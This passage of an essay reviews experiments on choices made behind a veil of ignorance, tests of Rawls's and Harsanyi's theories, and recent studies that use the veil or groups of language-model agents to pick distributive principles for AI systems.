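| 25 at €1,500, 75 at €2,500 | 5 at €500, 95 at €2,500 | 61% | 38% | 28% |
| 80 at €1,500, 20 at €2,500 | 5 at €500, 55 at €1,500, 40 at €2,500 | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| 80 at €1,500, 20 at €2,500 | 16 at €500, 84 at €2,500 | 56% | 41% | 51% |

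Firm A is the better choice in every row under both maximin and a floor of €1,500, so at most 26% of the students behind the veil can have been following either rule. Support for A rose to 45% when 20 people instead of 5 would earn €500, although the number of people at the bottom makes no difference under maximin.

Expected utility theory does not explain the answers either. In every row, moving from A to B raises four people from €1,500 to €2,500 for each person who falls to €500. Someone who maximizes expected utility must therefore choose the same firm every time, unless they are exactly indifferent. With the utility function used earlier for risk aversion, they would choose A if r is above about 1.75. Only 10% to 13% of students in each group answered all eight questions consistently with the theory, although random answers would have been consistent with it less than 1% of the time.

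Outside judges chose the safer firm more often than students behind the veil in all five rows, though the difference was statistically significant only in the third and fourth. The gap was largest in the third row, where five people would earn €500 and the other 95 would earn €2,500. An outsider sees that five people are certain to do badly, whereas someone thinking of their own prospects sees a 5% risk of doing badly. Bosmans and Schokkaert also compared the patterns in students' answers across questions. The patterns for outside judgments and private gambles differed most, and the pattern for choices behind the veil fell between them.

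Bernasconi had made the same three-way comparison in 2002 using more abstract questions, with pie charts instead of firms. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that he too found that outsiders and people behind the veil answered differently, so the story about firms probably did not cause the difference.

In *To be or not to be involved* (2009), Amiel, Cowell and Gaertner again used Alfaland, this time with five regions that had different incomes. Some respondents judged as outsiders, while others imagined having an equal chance of living in each region. Outsiders generally followed the standard axioms more closely, especially the transfer principle. The abstract of a 2006 version reports that the differences between the two roles "transcend the cultural background of respondents", but Schokkaert and Tarroux call the results mixed because students in Israel did not follow the general pattern.

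Pinto-Prades and Abellán-Perpiñán surveyed 300 people in the Barcelona area about health and found that respondents gave more weight to preventing deaths when they decided for others than when they chose behind a veil of ignorance.

These results agree with Aguiar and colleagues' paid experiment, in which detached observers proposed equal divisions more often than stakeholders behind a veil.

### Hypothetical answers and paid choices

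Questionnaires can cover medical need, inheritance or the income of a whole country, and respondents have no money to gain from a selfish answer. Schokkaert and Tarroux argue that this makes questionnaires a natural way to study what people think is right, though a poor way to predict what people will do.

The drawback is that respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly or by giving an answer that makes them look generous. Yaari and Bar-Hillel put most of their questions at the end of a university entrance examination, which probably made people attentive but may also have made them look for a correct answer. The list of options showed how much vitamin each man would get, so the equal amounts were easy to spot.

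Yaari and Bar-Hillel have some evidence that haste was not the problem. In another version of the fruit question, Jones and Smith differed only in their beliefs about how much vitamin the fruit contained. About half of the 145 respondents divided the fruit so that the amount of vitamin Jones thought he was getting equaled the amount Smith thought he was getting, although at least one of the two men had to be wrong. More than half of a group of 44 economists and graduate students did the same, after having several weeks to think about it.

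Wording is a more serious problem. Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2010) asked a representative sample of Finns two questions and used the answers to estimate inequality aversion with a coefficient that works like r. Answers to a question about raising taxes on the rich to help the poor, with some of the money lost in the transfer, implied a median coefficient below 0.5. Answers to a question about choosing between two wage distributions implied a median above 3. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sample table, someone with the first coefficient would choose the distribution with the highest average, while someone with the second would choose one with a higher floor. People may have disliked the tax because they distrust governments or think that workers should keep their pay.

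Further thought can also change the answers. Cookson and colleagues (2018) showed people in England a video of opposing arguments about health inequality, or gave them feedback on what their choices implied. Participants then gave less egalitarian answers, though they still put much more weight on the health of the poor.

Answers to more recent questionnaires also depend on wording. Costa-Font and Cowell found that the grandchild questions implied more aversion to inequality than direct questions did. They also cite a 2022 study by Bergolo and others, in which emphasizing the role of luck in people's incomes increased aversion to inequality.

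Paying people does not remove all these problems. A spectator who divides other people's money also loses nothing by giving a careless or self-flattering answer, although the answer affects how much those people receive.

In both questionnaires and paid experiments, support for maximin falls as helping the worst-off becomes more expensive. In a paid experiment by Hong and others (2015), participants divided money between two other people. When giving the poorer person one more unit cost the richer person one unit, the poorer person's average share was 47%. It fell to 22% when the cost was five units and to 17% at ten. Someone following maximin would have given both people the same amount at any cost.

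Questionnaires and paid experiments find different levels of support for maximin before the loss to others becomes extreme. In the second fruit question, Jones also lost five times what Smith gained from each grapefruit given to Smith, yet 82% chose maximin. Payment may not explain the difference, since Smith needed a vitamin and the people in the paid experiment were only receiving money. Results also vary among paid experiments. In a large and varied German sample, Müller and Renes (2017) found that 40% of participants chose the maximin division and only 10% the highest total.

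Questions about taxes produce less support for maximin. When Weinzierl asked Americans online to rank tax policies, they ranked one that required equal sacrifice from everyone above both the utilitarian and Rawlsian policies. A policy that combined different principles was even more popular.

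## Whether the choices can confirm or refute Rawls and Harsanyi

Apart from a few questionnaire cases, such as the one about fruit, only a minority of people choose what maximin requires. A guaranteed floor is far more popular. Frohlich and Oppenheimer took their version of this result to count against both Rawls and Harsanyi. The case against Rawls runs as follows:

1. If Rawls's theory is right, people behind a veil of ignorance will choose the difference principle.
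2. Participants in the laboratory are behind a veil of ignorance.
3. They choose a floor constraint instead.
4. Therefore Rawls's theory is wrong.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the experiments support the third premise well. But "veil of ignorance" may mean different things in the first two premises.

### What Rawls's theory implies for a laboratory

The abstract of *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* puts "predictions" in quotation marks when it describes what the experiments test. The caution is justified, because Rawls was arguing about what certain imaginary people would have reason to accept, not forecasting what students would do. In *What experiments can teach us about justice and impartiality*, Allard and Cova make this point against the claim that the experiments refute Rawls. They say that Rawls worked out his parties' choice from decision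 theory, so nobody can infer it from the behaviour of real people.

The parties in Rawls's original position are rational, take no interest in one another's fortunes, and do not know the odds. They choose once, for their whole lives and their descendants' lives. The students in the experiments still had their political views and sympathies, and their choices applied only to one afternoon.

Rawls also recommended maximin only under three conditions, which the laboratory experiments hardly meet. Students who knew that a random draw would assign the classes could guess at the odds. They had no reason to stop caring about money above the minimum, and even the lowest class took some money home. His argument for maximin therefore does not imply that people would choose it in these experiments.

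Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, describe further mismatches. Most experiments hid only the participants' income class, not their gender or race. The experiments also used income to represent all of Rawls's primary goods, including the social conditions for self-respect. Finally, they asked participants which principle they preferred, whereas Rawls asks what rational representatives of free and equal citizens would agree to.

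Experimenters have most neglected Rawls's ranking of liberty and opportunity above income. Bruner's 2018 chapter, *Decisions behind the veil*, partly filled this gap by adding fair equality of opportunity to the principles tested. Its design could detect a strict ranking, in which people satisfy one principle fully before they consider another. Participants widely supported both utilitarianism and fair equality of opportunity, but they put utilitarianism first, the reverse of Rawls's order. This challenges Rawls more directly than another vote against the difference principle would, although the experiment left out basic liberties.

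### Frohlich and Oppenheimer's reply

Frohlich and Oppenheimer anticipated the objection that a laboratory is not the original position, but they do not accept it as a sufficient answer to their experiments. They cite Plato, who conceded in the *Republic* that nobody could build his ideal state exactly and asked readers to accept a close approximation. They propose varying the conditions to see whether people's choices move towards the theory as the conditions improve. A defender of Rawls then has to say which condition matters, so that experimenters can vary it.

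Researchers have widened the spread of incomes, presented payoffs as losses and hidden the odds, without producing widespread support for maximin. In the Taiwanese experiment, people who received a low share of the money would also lose a useful tool. This led many to choose the even split, but that choice is consistent with both Harsanyi's theory and Rawls's.

The comparison with physics fails in one respect. Physicists cannot produce a perfect vacuum, but they can use a theory of air resistance to calculate how far a falling feather should lag behind a stone. Frohlich and Oppenheimer acknowledge that approximations need "bridge concepts" of this kind, but nobody has supplied them for the veil. No theory specifies how much support for the highest floor should rise when the stakes go from $40 to $4,000. So finding no change in support over a small range of stakes is weak evidence about what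 people would choose with lifetime stakes.

Some conditions are also hard to approximate because Rawls left them vague. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* raises the question of whether a person's income ambitions belong behind the veil. Hiding them seems to be in the spirit of the exercise, but people without any values would have no basis for choosing. This is also a problem for Rawls's defenders. If no feasible experiment comes close enough to the original position to count, the claim about what its parties would choose rests on Rawls's own reasoning, which differs from Harsanyi's.

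The results therefore do not prove Rawls wrong, but they weaken one claim that readers might take from him, namely that ordinary people would converge on the difference principle if they did not know their own interests. Participants in the experiments so far have converged on something else.

The first premise is easier to satisfy when philosophers use a simpler veil. Paulo and Pölzler's example comes from a dispute about quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines how long and how well patients will live. Peter Singer and others imagined two rational egoists who both need a treatment that only one can have. Each knows the details of both patients but not which patient they are. Singer and his co-authors claimed that the egoists would give the treatment to whoever had more to gain from living. An experimenter can put people in nearly this position, at least hypothetically, and the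 argument would be weaker if a clear majority chose differently.

### Average utility and average income

The argument against Harsanyi has a different fault. Frohlich and Oppenheimer describe him as assuming that people are indifferent to risk, and their booklet presents his view as maximizing average income. But Harsanyi predicted that people would maximize average *utility*. If an extra dollar matters more to the poor, someone maximizing average utility will give up some average income to protect them. In the sample table, a moderately cautious follower of Harsanyi picks the same distribution as a supporter of a $14,000 floor. Few groups maximized average income, which shows that few people valued every dollar equally, but Harsanyi never claimed that people do.

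The two views do differ on whether the rarity of a bad outcome matters. Suppose everyone in one society has $20,000, while in another most people have $24,000 and a few have $10,000. Someone with a strict floor of $12,000 rejects the second society however few the poor are. Harsanyi's chooser, however risk-averse, accepts it if the poor are rare enough. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, fewer than one person in seven must be poor. With a coefficient of 8, the threshold is about one in 177.

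The assumption responsible is the continuity axiom, which requires that if someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. A strict floor and maximin both violate it, because neither allows any chance of falling below the line, however small. Daskal (2015) argues in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* that this seemingly harmless axiom is central to the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls. An experimenter could test the axiom by holding the incomes fixed and shrinking the share of people at the bottom.

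Three kinds of result would count against Harsanyi's account as a description of how people choose:

- People refuse to let anyone fall below the floor even when almost nobody would.
- People make choices behind the veil that no single utility function can explain. Most of the Leuven students who compared firms did this.
- People with an equal chance of every position choose differently from how they choose in a private lottery over the same amounts, as many of the students in Xiamen did.

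The third is the weakest, because Harsanyi can allow people's utility to depend on what others get. The second is harder for his theory to accommodate, but the theory concerns rational choosers, and he could reply that the Leuven students made mistakes. Evidence against the theory as an ideal would have to come from people who understood the axioms, saw that their choices violated them and still stood by those choices. The veil experiments have not usually given participants the chance to check their choices against the axioms and reconsider them.

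### Extra weight for the worse-off

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) offers an alternative to both expected utility and maximin. Buchak accepts Harsanyi's assumptions that a person behind the veil has an equal chance of being anyone and that people's utilities can be compared, but she rejects expected utility as the rule for choosing among risks. She thinks a rational person may give worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify.

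Her rule is easiest to follow if we build up a society's utility in steps. Suppose 20% of people have a utility of 1, 50% have 4, 29% have 6 and 1% have 7. Everyone gets at least 1. Then 80% get 3 more, 30% get a further 2, and 1% get a further 1. Multiplying each step by the share of people who reach it gives the ordinary average:

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

Buchak replaces each share with a weight. A cautious person might use the square of the share, so that benefits reaching fewer people count for disproportionately less:

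1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.1001

Harsanyi's chooser narrowly prefers the unequal society to one where everyone has a utility of 4, while the cautious chooser clearly prefers the equal one. Buchak's rule becomes maximin if it gives no weight to benefits that don't reach everybody, so her view lies between Harsanyi's and Rawls's.

Reasonable people differ in how cautious they are, so Buchak needs a reason to pick one set of weights for everybody. She finds it in how we choose for other people. Suppose an acquaintance has a shoulder injury that is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle very painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle slightly. You might risk the heat on yourself, but Buchak thinks you should give him ice unless you know that he would take the risk. Under her more general Risk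 Principle, anyone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should use the most cautious reasonable attitude.

Behind the veil everyone adopts that attitude, which leads to a principle that gives more weight to people the worse off they are, without ignoring anyone. Buchak defends these weights by starting from the idea that a policy must be justified to everyone who would have done better under another. In her view, the worse-off are owed a stronger justification, but the better-off are owed one too, and she doubts that they could easily accept losing 2,000 units of utility so that the worse-off could gain 10.

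Buchak's rule also fits the popular choice in the laboratory. If utility is simply income and the weights are squared shares, the four distributions in the sample table are worth about $17,540, $17,570, $17,820 and $17,100. Distribution 3 ranks highest, as it does under a $14,000 floor. Someone who chooses it may therefore be following a floor constraint, Harsanyi's rule or Buchak's.

Her principle depends on the attitude to risk that we owe to strangers, so measurements of how people actually take risks do not test it directly. She notes that using typical attitudes behind the veil would give extra weight to the very best-off as well as the worst-off, since people tend to overweight small chances of very good and very bad outcomes. The Leuven students did not use squared weights either. Anyone using squared weights who chose the safer firm when 20 people in 100 would otherwise earn €500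 would also have chosen it when only 5 would. Behind the veil, far fewer students chose it in the second case than in the first.

Buchak makes a related claim that can be tested. She expects people to accept more risk for themselves than inequality for others, since they may be bolder with their own lives than with a stranger's. She cites a study by Eric Nord in which people judging health outcomes counted the interests of the worst-off about five times as much as those of the best-off, but were much less cautious for themselves. In four of the five Leuven comparisons described earlier, outside judges chose the safer firm more often than students considering only their own risk. In Traub and colleagues' experiment, however, umpires were less averse to inequality than people with a stake when nobody knew the odds.

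Buchak's critics object to her theory rather than the data. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) argues that her use of the veil leads to choices that everyone affected would rationally reject. This can happen with squared weights. Suppose one policy gives Ann 21 and Bob 10 for certain, while another gives Ann 20 and Bob an even chance of 8 or 14. Ann prefers the first policy, and so does Bob, because he values his gamble at 8 + 0.25 × 6 = 9.5. But someone with an equal chance of being Ann or Bob values the first policy at 12.75 and the second at 12.875, and so picks the second, which both Ann and Bob would reject.

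In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) argues that the equal-chances assumption requires the parties to have information they would not be allowed under Rawls's ideals. He concludes that Buchak's rule may suit some distributive questions but not the one Rawls asked.

### Many original positions

Harsanyi, Rawls and Buchak each describe a different choice under the same name.

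| | Chance of being each person | What the chooser can compare | Rule for choosing | Principle that results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Unknown | Who is worst off | Maximin | Difference principle |
| Harsanyi | Equal | Everyone's utility | Expected utility | Highest average utility |
| Buchak | Equal | Everyone's utility | Cautious weighting of outcomes | Extra weight for the worse-off |

Gaus and Thrasher (2015), in *Rational choice and the original position*, describe a structure that arguments like those of Rawls and Harsanyi can share, in which a principle is justified because certain choosers would rationally select it under certain conditions. On this reading, the choice is the source of the justification, to which the conditions also contribute, rather than evidence that the principle was already correct.

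This makes it hard for an experiment to decide between the models. A study can show how people choose when they have equal chances and when the odds are unknown, but not which of these is the fair way to set up the choice. Buchak, for example, assumes equal chances because they express equal treatment, not because anyone behind the veil would have evidence for them. A finding that people who don't know the odds do not treat them as equal would therefore not refute her assumption.

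De Coninck and Van De Putte's *Original position arguments* describes an emerging view among some philosophers that such arguments cannot single out one principle of justice but do help people sort out their intuitions about fair procedures. Experiments fit this view fairly well, because they show which changes in a procedure alter people's choices.

### Whether opinions can settle what is just

Even a perfect experiment would show only what people choose, and people can agree on something unjust. Frohlich and Oppenheimer accept this about opinion polls but treat choices behind a veil as different, on the premise that any principle unanimously accepted under ideal conditions of impartiality is a valid principle of justice. No experiment can establish that premise. Nozick, who thought that justice depends on how people came by their property, would reject it whatever the groups chose.

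Rawls can less easily dismiss evidence about what people think. In a 1974 lecture that Allard and Cova discuss, he compared the moral theorist to an observer who sets out the structure of other people's moral conceptions, and called this "a kind of psychology". In his method, reflective equilibrium, the theorist adjusts principles and considered judgments until they fit together. The wider form of the method is meant to identify the principles people would accept after considering the alternatives and the reasons for them.

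The original position is part of this process. Rawls was prepared to change its description if it produced principles that clashed with our firmest judgments, so a single laboratory result would not refute him. But his derivation then depends on judgments about fairness that he thought his readers shared, and researchers can test whether they do.

Surveys suggest that most people's judgments combine several principles. In a 1999 survey of 30,000 Europeans, which Allard and Cova summarize, 90% agreed that a just society must meet basic needs, 81% that it must recognize merit and 65% that it must eliminate big income inequalities. Allard and Cova also asked people about an imaginary society where pay perfectly reflected effort, talent and contribution. The minimum wage was $1,000 a month, but basic needs cost $1,400. Between 58% and 66% of participants raised the minimum wage, many to $1,450,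 just enough to cover those needs. When basic needs cost $200 instead, between 36% and 50% still raised it.

These answers seem to support a floor alongside merit more than the difference principle. But quick survey answers are not considered judgments in Rawls's sense, and people's stated principles can differ from the ones their decisions follow. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sessions came closer to Rawls's method because students tried out the rules and argued about them. Their booklet, though, gave no arguments for the difference principle, so the students never heard Rawls's case from reciprocity or publicity. An experiment that presented the best case for each rule would be a better test.

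Rawls also thought that a principle must be able to keep the support of people who live under it. According to Allard and Cova, the political philosopher David Miller similarly thinks that a theory of justice should be "publicly justifiable", so ordinary beliefs limit which theories a society could adopt. Critics can reply that an unpopular principle may still be just. That reply is fair if philosophy aims only at the truth about justice, but it is less useful to someone who wants principles that citizens can accept.

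Rawls claims that people would be more willing to live under his principle than under a rule with a lower minimum. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's working groups continued to support the floor constraint after paying or receiving transfers, but these sessions don't test Rawls's comparison because none of the groups worked under a rule that maximized the floor.

Miller's theory gives another reason to be careful about applying the choices of five students to a whole country. He holds that the right principle depends on the relationship between people. Need matters most among people bound by solidarity, desert among those who cooperate for gain, and equality among citizens. The group that chose equal pay for its own five members but not for a larger society made this kind of distinction.

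Another objection is that untrained people's intuitions are too unreliable to matter. Paulo and Pölzler answer that some of the same influences affect philosophers, such as the order in which they read cases. Experimenters can also exclude people who fail to understand the task, or run the same studies on philosophers.

Paulo and Pölzler also suggest testing the veil itself. If it makes people impartial, their judgments should depend less on who they are. Allard and Cova describe a study of scarce medical care during the COVID-19 pandemic. In it, older people were less willing than younger ones to give priority to the young, but the gap was much smaller among people who had first considered the problem from behind a veil. Paulo and Pölzler's other test is whether irrelevant details change the result. The Taiwanese participants did poorly on that test, since changing the order of the questions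 nearly doubled their support for the even division.

### What experiments can and cannot reach

Experiments can provide evidence on these claims:

- Diverse people can agree on a distributive rule, given enough time and the right voting procedure.
- A veil of ignorance makes judgments less dependent on the judge's own position.
- People's choices behind a veil fit expected utility, maximin or some other rule.
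- People still accept a principle after hearing the best arguments for its rivals.
- People go on working, and go on supporting a principle, once they know what it costs them.

They cannot settle these:

- Being chosen behind a veil is what makes a principle just.
- A fair choice gives the parties equal chances, or no information about chances at all.
- A person who knowingly breaks the axioms of expected utility is irrational.
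- Idealized parties choosing for whole lives have good reason to use maximin.
- Basic liberties should take priority over income, however many people would trade them.

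## What the results show about rules for machines

Courts already use algorithms to help decide who gets bail, and police forces use them to decide where to send officers. People disagree about what rules such systems should follow. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have suggested choosing the rules from behind a veil of ignorance and have tested which rules people choose that way.

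### A principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five online experiments with 2,508 people in the United Kingdom and analysed the choices of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees in separate fields and earned a bonus that grew with their harvest. Some fields were dense and others sparse. An AI assistant also harvested trees, and the participant chose which of two principles it would follow:

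- "Collect as many trees as possible", which sent the assistant to the dense fields, where it could gather more.
- "Collect trees for the players who are most disadvantaged", which sent it to the sparse fields.

The researchers describe the second principle as maximizing the lowest harvest, which corresponds to maximizing the floor. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and the others chose afterward. The other three players were computer programs, although most participants believed they were people.

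| Experiment | People analysed | Odds ratio for helping the disadvantaged (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Written description of the game | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2. Larger repeat of the first | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3. Game played in real time | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4. Participants knew the others were programs | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5. Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | Not significant (p = 0.21) |

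The veil had a significant effect in the first four experiments, and a majority of people behind it told the assistant to help the least advantaged. An odds ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely to choose the second principle. A ratio of 2.6 would raise the share who chose it from 50% to 72%.

Gabriel and McKee (2023), in *How can we build human values into AI?*, a post on DeepMind's website, state that the pattern appeared in all five versions. That overstates the result of the fifth experiment, in which participants saw bar charts of each principle's effects but no description in words. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people need the words to reason morally about the principles. But the experiment was small and could easily have missed an effect of the size found in experiments 2 and 3. If the wording did matter, some of the support for the second principle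 may have come from the word "disadvantaged", since the first principle mentions nobody.

Participants could not choose either of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's compromise rules. Someone who wanted a guaranteed minimum harvest and otherwise as many trees as possible had to pick one of the extremes, and many such people would presumably choose to help the worst-off. The result is therefore compatible with the popularity of the floor constraint in the earlier group experiments. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing "hybrid" principles, as well as principles that give everyone equal benefits or equal time.

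### Caution or a sense of fairness

Weidinger and colleagues argue that people behind the veil were thinking about fairness and not mainly protecting themselves. In the first experiment, willingness to take risks, measured by questionnaire, explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil. Political orientation explained 2.5% on one measure and 1.0% on another. Whether participants mentioned fairness or equality when giving reasons for their choice explained 51.2%.

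The comparison is biased towards fairness because the two measures are so different. Attitude to risk was measured with a general question, while fairness was measured from participants' answers to "Why did you choose this principle?", given after they had chosen and seen the result. Someone's explanation of a choice will nearly always match that choice better than a general attitude does. People may also describe insuring themselves as fairness. One participant wrote that, since they did not know which field they would get, they "might as well make it more fair for everyone".

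The fourth experiment points to a larger role for caution. Participants knew they were playing with computer programs, so no other person could gain or lose, but the veil still made them more likely to help the sparse fields. A wish to protect themselves easily explains this. Mentions of fairness still accounted for 29.8% of the variation, compared with 8.9% for attitudes to risk, which suggests that people talk about fairness even when nobody else is affected. But participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often when they thought the others were human, so concern for other people may have played some part.

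After the game, the researchers asked participants which principle they would choose for another round if they were placed in a new random field. They were most interested in people whose first choice had helped them but would now work against them. In the second experiment, among such people who had first chosen to help the disadvantaged, 66% of those behind the veil kept that choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among those who had first chosen to maximize the harvest, the figures were 29% and 33%.

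Weidinger and colleagues connect this with Rawls's idea that people should continue to endorse a principle after the veil lifts. A simpler explanation is that the veil changed the mix of people who chose the principle. People who knew they had a sparse field and told the assistant to help sparse fields were often just following their own interests, so one would expect them to switch when their interests changed. People behind the veil did not know their field, so those who chose the same principle and then drew a sparse field included fewer who had chosen it only out of self-interest. That difference could produce the gap between 66% and 30% even if the veil made no one more committed. The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by standing by a principle.

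### Dilemmas about harm

Another set of experiments seems to point the opposite way. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 people, in which thinking behind a veil moved people towards the greatest total benefit. The experiments used life-and-death dilemmas and a real choice between a more effective and a less effective charity.

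In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person off a footbridge into its path. Relatively few people approve of pushing. Some participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six, and said what they would want if they cared only about themselves. They would have a five-in-six chance of living if someone pushes, and a one-in-six chance if no one does. They then judged the original dilemma, and were more likely to approve of pushing than people who had not done the exercise.

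The exercise involves arithmetic and imagining other people's positions, either of which might change a judgment. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) describes how an earlier experiment with 735 people checked for this. A self-driving car could either kill nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. One group imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being a pedestrian, which gave them an equal chance of being any of the ten people. A comparison group imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger. Both groups did similar arithmetic, but only the first group's odds were impartial, and that group was later more willing to approve of a car that saved the larger number.

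The dilemmas about deaths hardly distinguish between Harsanyi's and Rawls's principles, although the results seem to support Harsanyi. Somebody dies whether or not the sixth person is pushed off the footbridge, so the worst outcome is the same and maximin favours neither choice. The stricter version of the difference principle then compares the second-worst position, which is another death if nobody pushes and survival if somebody does, so it also favours saving the five. In the harvesting game, where the results seem to support Rawls, the principle that gives the highest total leaves the worst-off player with less.

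The 2021 experiments on ventilators have the same feature. A hospital has one ventilator left for two patients, a 65-year-old who arrived first and a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Whoever gets it will live to 80. Participants behind the veil imagined an even chance of being either patient:

| Who gets the ventilator | Older patient's age at death | Younger patient's age at death | Average |
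|---|---|---|---|
| The one who arrived first | 80 | 25 | 52.5 |
| The younger one | 65 | 80 | 72.5 |

In the two experiments, with 414 and 1,276 Americans, the veil exercise moved people towards saving the younger patient. Older participants changed most, from opposing that choice to supporting it. A supporter of either Rawls or Harsanyi could welcome this result, because saving the younger patient gives a longer average life and also a longer life to whoever dies earlier.

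The objections to the utilitarian answers in these cases are mostly about how the results are achieved. Pushing someone off a bridge uses that person as a tool, and passing over the patient who arrived first breaks a rule that treats every age alike. Participants in the veil exercise are asked only which outcome they would prefer for themselves, given their chances, so the exercise tends to weaken these objections, whether or not they are mistaken. This matters for a developer who wants a machine to respect limits on how it achieves good results, because a choice made behind the veil may leave those limits out.

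Judgments about self-driving cars also depend on how people imagine their own involvement. Bruno et al. (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, tested one veil modelled on Rawls's original position and another on Harsanyi's equal chances. Both the veil and personal involvement affected moral judgments, and people who were personally involved made fewer utilitarian choices. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, relate people's preferences to whether they can see the pedestrian's point of view as well as the passenger's.

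### Groups of language models

Researchers have also asked AI systems to choose a distributive rule themselves. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) ran Frohlich and Oppenheimer's procedure with groups of AI agents, each controlled by a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text).

The researchers had to adapt the experiment for the agents. They told the agents to behave like college students and credited their earnings to an imaginary bank balance. The agents spoke in turn, for up to ten rounds by default, and could not propose their own rules, although a few human groups had combined a floor with a limit on the range. The table shows what each set of groups chose. The main run used three of Google's Gemini models, and the last three rows come from runs with similar models in different languages.

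| Groups | Floor constraint | Highest floor | Highest average | Range constraint | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 human groups | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 33 in the main run | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 33 on Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 33 on other US models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 34 in English | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 34 in Mandarin | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 34 in Spanish | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

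Deck and colleagues conclude that AI groups prefer the same rule as human groups but agree more often, with 9.1% failing to agree compared with 20.6% of human groups. The human figure is misleading because its seven failures must be the Polish groups whose sessions the organisers cut short. Those were the only failures in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's whole series, and the other 27 human groups in Deck and colleagues' table match, rule by rule, the 27 basic sessions that produced a choice. Deck and colleagues nevertheless describe the human discussions as having unlimited time.

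All 64 North American groups that needed unanimity reached it, so the AI groups agreed slightly less often than people who had time to talk. The claim that AI groups converged more strongly on the floor constraint is also weaker when the seven groups that failed to agree are excluded. Among the rest, 29 of 30 AI groups chose it, compared with 23 of 27 human groups, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.18 in an exact test). The agents' individual rankings moved closer to the group's choice than the students' did, which is better evidence that AI groups are more uniform.

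The choice of model made a much larger difference. Groups built on three Chinese models (from the DeepSeek, ChatGLM and Qwen families) chose the highest floor almost as often as a floor constraint, while only one of the 81 human groups that made a choice chose the highest floor. The evidence is too weak to attribute this difference to Chinese culture. The language of the discussion does not explain it, since Mandarin-speaking agents in the language runs chose the highest floor in only one of 34 groups. Three models are also a small sample of a country's systems, and the totals do not show whether one model accounts for most of the 14 groups that chose the highest floor.

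Language also affected whether groups agreed. Spanish-speaking groups failed to agree 15 times out of 34, compared with four failures in English. The Spanish-speaking agents began with more varied rankings and kept more of that variety during the discussion. A developer who relied on such groups for advice might therefore get a different answer by switching the language, even though the four rules stay the same in translation.

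Agreement between AI groups and human groups is also weak evidence that both have found a good rule. Language models learn from published text, which probably includes accounts of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment and its best-known result, so an agent that favours a floor constraint may be repeating the literature. The choices of five agents running on the same model are also not independent, since whatever inclines one towards a rule is likely to incline the others too.

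### Models that divide goods

A model that endorses a rule may not apply it. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked models to divide goods fairly between other people. They illustrate the problem with two people and three goods, here called X, Y and Z. The first person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25.

| Aim | First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each |
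|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value | Z | X | 35 and 35 |
| No envy | X | Y | 45 and 40 |
| Maximin | X | Y and Z | 45 and 65 |
| Highest total | X and Z | Y | 80 and 40 |

In the first two divisions, one good goes to nobody. "No envy" means that neither person would prefer the other's share. Hosseini and Khanna did not include a floor constraint. A floor of 40 would lead to the division with the highest total, and a floor of 45 would lead to the maximin division.

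The researchers took ten problems like this from an earlier study of human participants and put each one 100 times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. People often chose the most equal division, but the models rarely did unless it was also free of envy. Maximin influenced the models' answers only when several divisions were free of envy. When nobody told the models to be fair, they tended to maximize the total.

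When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked from a list, they consistently chose the equal division, which they had rarely produced on their own. This may be partly because finding a fair division is harder than recognizing one. The models' answers also shifted when Hosseini and Khanna cast them as one of the recipients, whereas human answers did not change significantly. The principle a model appears to follow depends on how researchers ask for it, as do people's choices between rules and between distributions.

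Developers have since replaced these 2024 models. Deck and colleagues call findings about AI agents "time-bound snapshots" for this reason. Decades of experiments have found that people prefer some guaranteed minimum, but there is no reason to expect a model's preference to carry over to its next version.

### From a laboratory choice to a machine's rule

The experiments alone do not show that an AI system should produce the greatest total benefit subject to a guaranteed floor, even if people behind a veil usually choose a floor. Several steps in that argument need other support.

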